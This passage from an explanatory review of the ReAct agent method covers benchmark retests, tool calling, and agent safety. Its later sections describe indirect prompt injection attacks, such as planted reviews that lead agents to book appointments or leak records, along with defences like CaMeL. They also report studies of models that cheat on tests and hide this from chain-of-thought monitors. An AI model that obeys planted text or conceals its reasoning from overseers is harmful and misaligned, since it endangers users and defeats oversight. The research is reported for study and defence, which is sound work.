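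Another change replaced every thought with advice to take a deep breath and work step by step. GPT-3.5-Turbo and both versions of GPT-4 did slightly better, though they should have done worse if the content of the thoughts mattered. Claude Opus fell from 56.6% to 30%, or from 34 games to 18 out of 60, a drop too large to attribute to chance. GPT-3.5-Instruct fell by almost ten percentage points.

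Those two models were also the only ones that did better with ReAct than with acting alone. Informative thoughts may help models that can act on them, which is a simpler explanation than the one Bhambri and colleagues give. GPT-3.5-Turbo mostly couldn't act on its thoughts, as about 80% of them came just before an invalid command, compared with 40% for GPT-3.5-Instruct.

Bhambri and colleagues conclude that ReAct's success comes mainly from exemplars that closely resemble the test tasks. When both exemplars came from a different type of task, every model scored below 7%. But this change removed commands the models needed as well as a pattern of reasoning, because the prompt didn't list the commands and the models could learn them only from the exemplars. For heating tasks, the replacement exemplars showed how to put an object somewhere but not the command for heating.

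A smaller experiment avoids this problem. GPT-3.5-Instruct's success at putting two objects somewhere fell from 52% to 9% when the exemplars showed only one object, even though both tasks use the same commands. This is strong evidence of poor generalisation, but only for one model, which is now old.

The test with synonyms is much weaker. Bhambri and colleagues replaced the names of objects and places in the exemplars, such as "cabinet" with "cupboard", and GPT-3.5-Turbo's success fell from 27.6% to 1.6%. The prompt in their appendix shows that the replacement also altered parts of other words. "Potato" became "saucepanato", and because "pen" became "ballpointpen", the command "open" became "oballpointpen". A model that copied "oballpointpen" from the exemplar would have given a command the game doesn't recognise.

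Output format caused other failures too. GPT-4o scored zero with every prompt because it added explanations to its commands, and the game couldn't parse them. The Claude models also scored zero until the researchers added an instruction to give only the action, but the same instruction cut GPT-3.5-Turbo's success rate to about 1%. On WebShop, no model exceeded 9% with any prompt, including the original, so those results are weak evidence about the value of thoughts.

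### Retests on newer models

The ReAct team does not appear to have published a reply, but other researchers have since compared agents with and without thoughts. *ReflAct* (Kim, Rhee and colleagues, 2025) and *Verify-Backtrack Loop* (Liu, Kang and colleagues, 2026) both used the same number of ALFWorld games as the original paper.

| Model | Year of test | No thoughts | Plan at the start only | ReAct |
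|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2025 | 76.1% | 85.8% | 85.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2025 | 43.3% | 59.0% | 53.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2025 | 21.6% | 30.6% | 29.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 2025 | 53.7% | 81.3% | 81.3% |
| GPT-4o | 2026 | 67.2% | not tested | 85.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2026 | 69.4% | not tested | 81.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 2026 | 71.6% | not tested | 84.3% |

Thoughts helped in all seven comparisons, including both with GPT-4o, which had scored zero in Bhambri and colleagues' tests. Planning only at the start did at least as well as thinking throughout, which supports their finding about alternation. On ScienceWorld, a set of simulated school experiments, the two approaches were also close for three of the four models, but Llama-3.1-8B succeeded 27.5% of the time with ReAct and 14.7% with only an initial plan.

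Kim and colleagues also measured how a thought affects the next action. They used entropy, which is low when a model puts nearly all its probability on one action and high when it spreads it over many:

*H* = −Σₐ *π*(*a* | *c*) log *π*(*a* | *c*)

Here *π*(*a* | *c*) is the probability of action *a* in context *c*. For Llama-3.1-8B, the average entropy was 1.23 without thoughts and 0.30 with them. A thought therefore concentrates more of the probability on one action, whether or not the thought is right. When the researchers inserted mistaken thoughts by hand, the wrong actions became more likely.

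This helps explain why thoughts help in some attempts and hurt in others. In one game, an agent looking for a bar of soap put back a soap bottle it had taken from a cabinet, then decided to search the same cabinet again and got stuck in a loop. Kim and colleagues changed the instruction so that the agent described its current state in relation to the goal, instead of thinking about what to do next. GPT-4o's success rate rose from 85.1% to 93.3%, and Llama-3.1-8B's from 29.1% to 60.5%. These gains strongly suggest that the content of the thoughts matters.

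Loops still occur with recent models. Liu and colleagues describe an agent using Qwen3.5-9B that had to settle a dinner bill through a simulated payment app. It kept calling functions that required a login until it ran out of steps. Liu and colleagues added a list of goals that the system checks and revises, so that a missing login becomes a separate goal. On the harder part of AppWorld, a benchmark of such tasks, this raised Qwen3.5-9B's success rate from 8.6% to 30.7%, but DeepSeek-V3.2's only from 56.1% to 60.0%.

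Scores still depend heavily on the setup. In *Embodied Task Planning via Graph-Informed Action Generation with Large Language Models* (2026), the much larger Qwen3-235B completed only 61% of ALFWorld games with ReAct. Gemini 2.5 Flash and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 got no score because they kept writing commands in a form the game didn't accept.

Outside these games, the benefit of extra thinking steps varies. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) reports that removing an agent's scratchpad for thoughts lowered its success on a set of abstract puzzles from 57.5% to 51.75%, but also cut the cost by 32%. *Thinking Is Not Telling* (2026) reports that, in tests on five models including GPT-5, requiring a thought before every step did not consistently help agents that deal with users.

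Some developers now train models to alternate reasoning with tool use, so the pattern no longer depends on exemplars. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) describes a model that keeps all its earlier reasoning in the context, as ReAct does. Other systems discard the reasoning after each turn and keep only the tool results. *DeepTool* (2026) compared the two approaches in a single system and found that keeping the earlier reasoning gave better results on all seven benchmarks.

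## Tool-using agents built on the ReAct loop, and their safety

Software developers began using ReAct within weeks of its publication. LangChain, an open-source library for building applications on language models, started in autumn 2022 as a side project of Harrison Chase. In *Reflections on Three Years of Building LangChain*, Chase (2025) recalls noticing common patterns in how people used the models and collecting them in a Python package. ReAct was one of those patterns. By late November 2022, about seven weeks after the ReAct preprint, LangChain's documentation page *Agents* (2022) listed two agents that used it. One required tools named "Search" and "Lookup", like the commands in the paper's Wikipedia experiments. The other worked with any set of tools, and the model chose among them using a short description of each.

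### From a prompt to a trained skill

In the original method, the model writes its command as ordinary text, and a program has to find the command in the output. As the ALFWorld tests showed, a few extra words can make this step fail. Built-in tool calling avoids much of the problem. The developer gives the model a list of tools and the inputs each one takes. The model has been trained on examples of such calls, and it returns its request in a fixed format that software can run directly. OpenAI added tool calling to its GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models in June 2023.

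LangChain's later agent framework, LangGraph, kept the ReAct name but changed the mechanism. According to its documentation, reposted as *Agent architectures*, the model still acts and observes in a loop, but it uses tool calling where the paper used prompting. LangChain's diagram of the loop shows only tool calls and their results, with no separate thought step. A "ReAct agent" in this sense can be closer to the paper's acting-only baseline than to ReAct itself, unless the prompt or training leads the model to reason.

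LangChain's *Function createAgent* presents the library's current agent as an implementation of ReAct based on the paper, and Google's *ReAct agent from scratch with Gemini and LangGraph* also names the ReAct paper as the origin of the pattern. LangChain's *create_react_agent* carries a warning that the prompt-based version is older and poorly suited to production, and recommends the newer function. Chase writes that version 1.0 of LangChain, released in October 2025, focuses on the tool-calling loop that is "now synonymous with 'agents'".

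Reasoning models brought the thoughts back, this time through training. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to teach o3 and o4-mini, released in April 2025, both how and when to use tools. Their system card describes the models using tools within their chains of thought, for example to search the web or crop an image. Anthropic's Claude models have a similar feature called "interleaved thinking". As Anthropic's *Thinking in tool and multi-turn workflows* explains, Claude can reason about each tool result before acting on it. Anthropic has also offered a "think" tool that works much like a thought in ReAct, letting Claude stop during a long series of tool calls to consider whether it has the information it needs.

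These trained models resemble ReAct, but there is no documented evidence that they derive from it. Alternating reasoning with tool use is a fairly natural thing to train once a model can do both, and developers could have come to it in more than one way.

### The ReAct agent as a baseline for evaluations

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) includes a ReAct agent in Inspect, its open-source framework for testing models. According to the agent's documentation page, *ReAct Agent*, ReAct is the most common architecture in agent frameworks and the baseline for measuring more complex agents. AISI adds that it can be surprisingly hard to hand-tune an agent that beats ReAct across a diverse set of tasks.

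Inspect's version runs tools in a loop and, by default, prompts the model to reason before it acts. The loop ends when the model calls a "submit" tool, which serves the same purpose as "finish" in the original Wikipedia experiments. Some other implementations end the loop when the model stops calling tools, but models sometimes generate text announcing a tool call without making the call. When this happens, Inspect sends a message encouraging the model to continue or submit. The example on the page is an agent for cybersecurity challenges, with a command line, a text editor and three attempts at each answer.

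A common baseline makes it easier to tell whether a better score comes from the model or from the software around it, but scores still depend on the settings. Inspect allows one attempt by default, and an agent that can try again after learning that its answer was wrong will score higher. Inspect can also shorten the history of a long task to fit the model's context window, which helps most on tasks with many steps.

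### Why observations are a security risk

In their ethics statement, Yao and colleagues warned that a language model connected to the web or a physical environment might look up private information or take harmful actions. They limited their own ReAct agents to Wikipedia and WebShop, which contained no private information, and gave them no dangerous actions. The agents couldn't edit Wikipedia, and their purchases in WebShop were simulated.

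Agents built since then often have access to email, files and payment systems, which makes the same loop much riskier. Everything the tools return goes into the context the model uses to choose its next action. If a web page or an email in that context contains an instruction, the model may follow it as though it came from the user. This is called indirect prompt injection because the attacker never talks to the agent. An agent can't avoid the problem by ignoring its observations, because it needs them to choose useful actions.

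Zhan, Liang and colleagues (2024) built *InjecAgent*, one of the first benchmarks of this weakness. They combined 17 user requests with 62 planted instructions to make 1,054 test cases. In one case, the user asks for reviews of a dentist, and one review contains an instruction to book an appointment. The attack succeeds if the agent makes the booking. Other planted instructions involve transferring money, unlocking a door or sending private records to a stranger.

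The researchers tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both with a ReAct prompt and with built-in tool calling. They also ran a reinforced version of each attack, which added a fixed phrase to the planted instruction. The table gives the share of valid outputs in which the attack succeeded.

| Agent | Planted instruction | Reinforced version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, ReAct prompt | 23.7% | 39.8% |
| GPT-4, ReAct prompt | 23.6% | 47.0% |
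| GPT-3.5, built-in tool calling | 3.8% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4, built-in tool calling | 6.6% | 7.1% |

The often-quoted figure of 24% for GPT-4 applies to the ReAct prompt, and the same family of models did far better with built-in tool calling. Training a model to call tools changes the model as well as the format, so this comparison doesn't show that the ReAct format caused the worse result. The ReAct prompt even included an instruction not to use tools in harmful ways.

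Attacks that tried to steal data needed the agent to retrieve the data and then send it to the attacker. With the ReAct prompt, GPT-4 retrieved the data in 32.7% of valid cases, and in 97.7% of those it went on to send it. With built-in tool calling, GPT-4 retrieved the data much less often, but always sent it when it did. A defence that acts only at the sending step would therefore have to stop nearly every attack that got that far.

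### Newer models and training against injection

Newer models are harder to attack, though a low attack rate can be misleading. Rashidi (2026), in *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, tested LangGraph's ReAct agent in 20 scenarios. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, followed the planted instruction in 12 scenarios when it was in the first tool result, four when it was in the second and two when it was in the third. The number fell mostly because the agent had often finished before reaching the instruction. Claude Haiku 4.5 never followed the instruction, but it also called few tools, so in some scenarios it never received the planted text. Zero successes in 20 scenarios is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 16%.

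For this reason, *RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026) recommends reporting the attack success rate alongside the share of tasks the agent completes with and without an attack. The paper tested Gemma-4-12B, an open model from Google, on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants instructions in the tool results of simulated work environments. Without a defence, 39.5% of attacks succeeded.

Some developers train models to resist planted instructions, but this can make the models less likely to follow any instruction in a tool result, including those the task requires. In one example, a user asked an agent to change a password without further help. This required a verification code, which the agent could retrieve with its tools. The original model fetched the code and changed the password, but the model trained to resist planted instructions stopped and asked the user for the code.

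Dhouib and colleagues address this by using the undefended model as a teacher. A frozen copy of the model invents tasks, including some where a tool result legitimately points to the next step, and solves them without any attack. A second copy then learns to give the same next-token probabilities when the tool results contain planted text. If *q*ᵢ is the frozen copy's distribution at position *i* and *p*ᵢ is the second copy's distribution given a context that may contain an injection, training minimises

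Σᵢ *D*(*q*ᵢ ∥ *p*ᵢ)

where *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The second copy therefore learns to behave as though the planted text weren't there, rather than to distrust tool results in general.

On AgentDojo, this reduced successful attacks from 39.5% to 1.0%. Task completion under attack rose from 64.0% to 80.5%, and completion without an attack fell by only one percentage point. An earlier training method, SecAlign++, was just as resistant but reduced completion without an attack by seven points.

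These attacks were static, meaning their wording didn't depend on the defence. A determined attacker can keep adjusting the text until something works. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks this way. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most had originally reported attack success rates near zero. The 1% figure is therefore good evidence of protection against known attacks, but much weaker evidence for new ones.

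### Fixing the plan before reading untrusted text

A different approach is to limit what planted text can do even if it fools a model. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) does this with a system called CaMeL. One model receives the user's request but none of the untrusted material, and writes a short program to carry out the request. A second model extracts information from the untrusted material but cannot use tools. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks the data against security rules before using a tool.

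Suppose a user asks an assistant to send a report to the address in some meeting notes. The program reads the notes, has the second model extract the address, and sends the report there. Text planted in the notes can't add a step that deletes the user's files, because the program's steps are already fixed. It could still supply a false address, so the system also needs rules about who may receive a report.

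Fixing the program in advance gives up some of the flexibility that made ReAct attractive. A fixed program for the Colorado orogeny question could pass the name "High Plains" from one search to the next, but could handle the name's ambiguity only if the first model had planned for it. On AgentDojo, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its security guarantees in place, while an undefended system completed 84%. The gap is likely to be larger on open-ended tasks, where much of the work is finding out what to do next.

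Programs can include alternative branches, which restores some flexibility but gives an attacker some influence. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends the design to groups of agents that delegate work to one another. A program might make one request of a second agent if a tool returns a certain value and a different request otherwise. Untrusted data can then determine which request the program makes, which the paper calls "branch steering", but it can't introduce a request that wasn't already in the plan. How much harm this allows depends on how dangerous the planned branches are.

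### Reading and editing an agent's thoughts

Yao and colleagues presented readable thoughts as a safety advantage. A person can see whether a claim came from the model or from a tool, look for the basis of a decision, and correct the agent when its reasoning goes wrong.

The ReAct paper shows that a person can correct an agent by editing its thoughts. Its example is an ALFWorld game that the agent had failed because one of its thoughts contained a false statement. A person deleted the statement from the thought at step 17 and added hints to the thought at step 23. The agent then changed course and completed the task. Editing two thoughts was much less work than typing dozens of actions. Editing an action would probably have helped less, since the agent could have kept reasoning from the same false statement.

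This was a single demonstration, and Yao and colleagues left a systematic study to later work. The person also added hints, so some of the success may have come from new information rather than from removing the mistake. The demonstration still shows that thoughts can influence later actions, although in other ALFWorld experiments some models did as well with uninformative thoughts.

Current products don't always let a person correct an agent by editing its thoughts. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic requires developers to return the model's earlier thinking unchanged with each new request, and attaches a signature that ties that thinking to the conversation. A person therefore can't rewrite a thought and let the agent continue from it, but can still interrupt the agent or give it a new instruction.

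A deeper problem with inspection is that a thought can affect what a model does without mentioning everything else that affected it. Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it reflects what led to the answer. A person who reads unfaithful reasoning may approve a decision for the wrong reasons.

An early attempt to improve faithfulness used an idea close to least-to-most prompting. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues at Anthropic (2023) had a model split a question into subquestions. In one version, the model answered each subquestion in a separate context, without seeing the original question, and then combined the answers. Least-to-most prompting instead keeps the earlier questions and answers in view. To measure faithfulness, the researchers cut the reasoning short or inserted mistakes and checked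 whether the final answer changed, since an answer that stays the same probably didn't depend on the reasoning. Separate contexts made the reasoning more faithful than an ordinary chain of thought, but the answers were somewhat less accurate.

### Can monitors rely on chains of thought?

Reasoning models made the question more pressing, because their long chains of thought give a monitor much more to read. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested how much these chains leave out. They added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where a hint had changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

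They also trained a model in settings where it could earn rewards by exploiting a flaw instead of solving the problem. The model learned to exploit the flaw more than 99% of the time, but in most of the settings it mentioned doing so in fewer than 2% of its chains of thought. In those settings, a monitor that checked the chains of thought for admissions would have missed nearly all of the exploitation.

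Results from OpenAI are more encouraging. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) studied a reasoning model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks, for instance by making tests pass without writing working code. The model often stated its plan to cheat in its chain of thought. A GPT-4o monitor caught 95% of the cheating when it could read the chain of thought and 60% when it could see only the actions.

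The difficulty of the behaviour may explain much of the difference. A model can take a hint on a multiple-choice question without writing anything about it, whereas cheating on a programming task usually takes some planning. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) make a similar argument in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*. When a task was too hard for the models to do without writing out their reasoning, they could hide their aims from a monitor only with substantial help, such as detailed strategies written by people. If this holds for more capable models, monitoring should work best on complicated misbehaviour and worst on simple decisions, such as following a one-line instruction planted in an email. Monitoring would then give less protection as models become able to do more without writing out their reasoning.

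Training could also remove the advantage. When Baker and colleagues penalised their model for thoughts about cheating, it learned to leave its intentions out of the chain of thought and continued to cheat. They therefore advise developers against training chains of thought to look good, even though this means tolerating some unpleasant ones. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, including researchers from several leading AI companies and AISI, calls monitoring a "fragile" opportunity. It recommends that developers measure how well monitoring works for each new model and consider the results when deciding how to train and release it.
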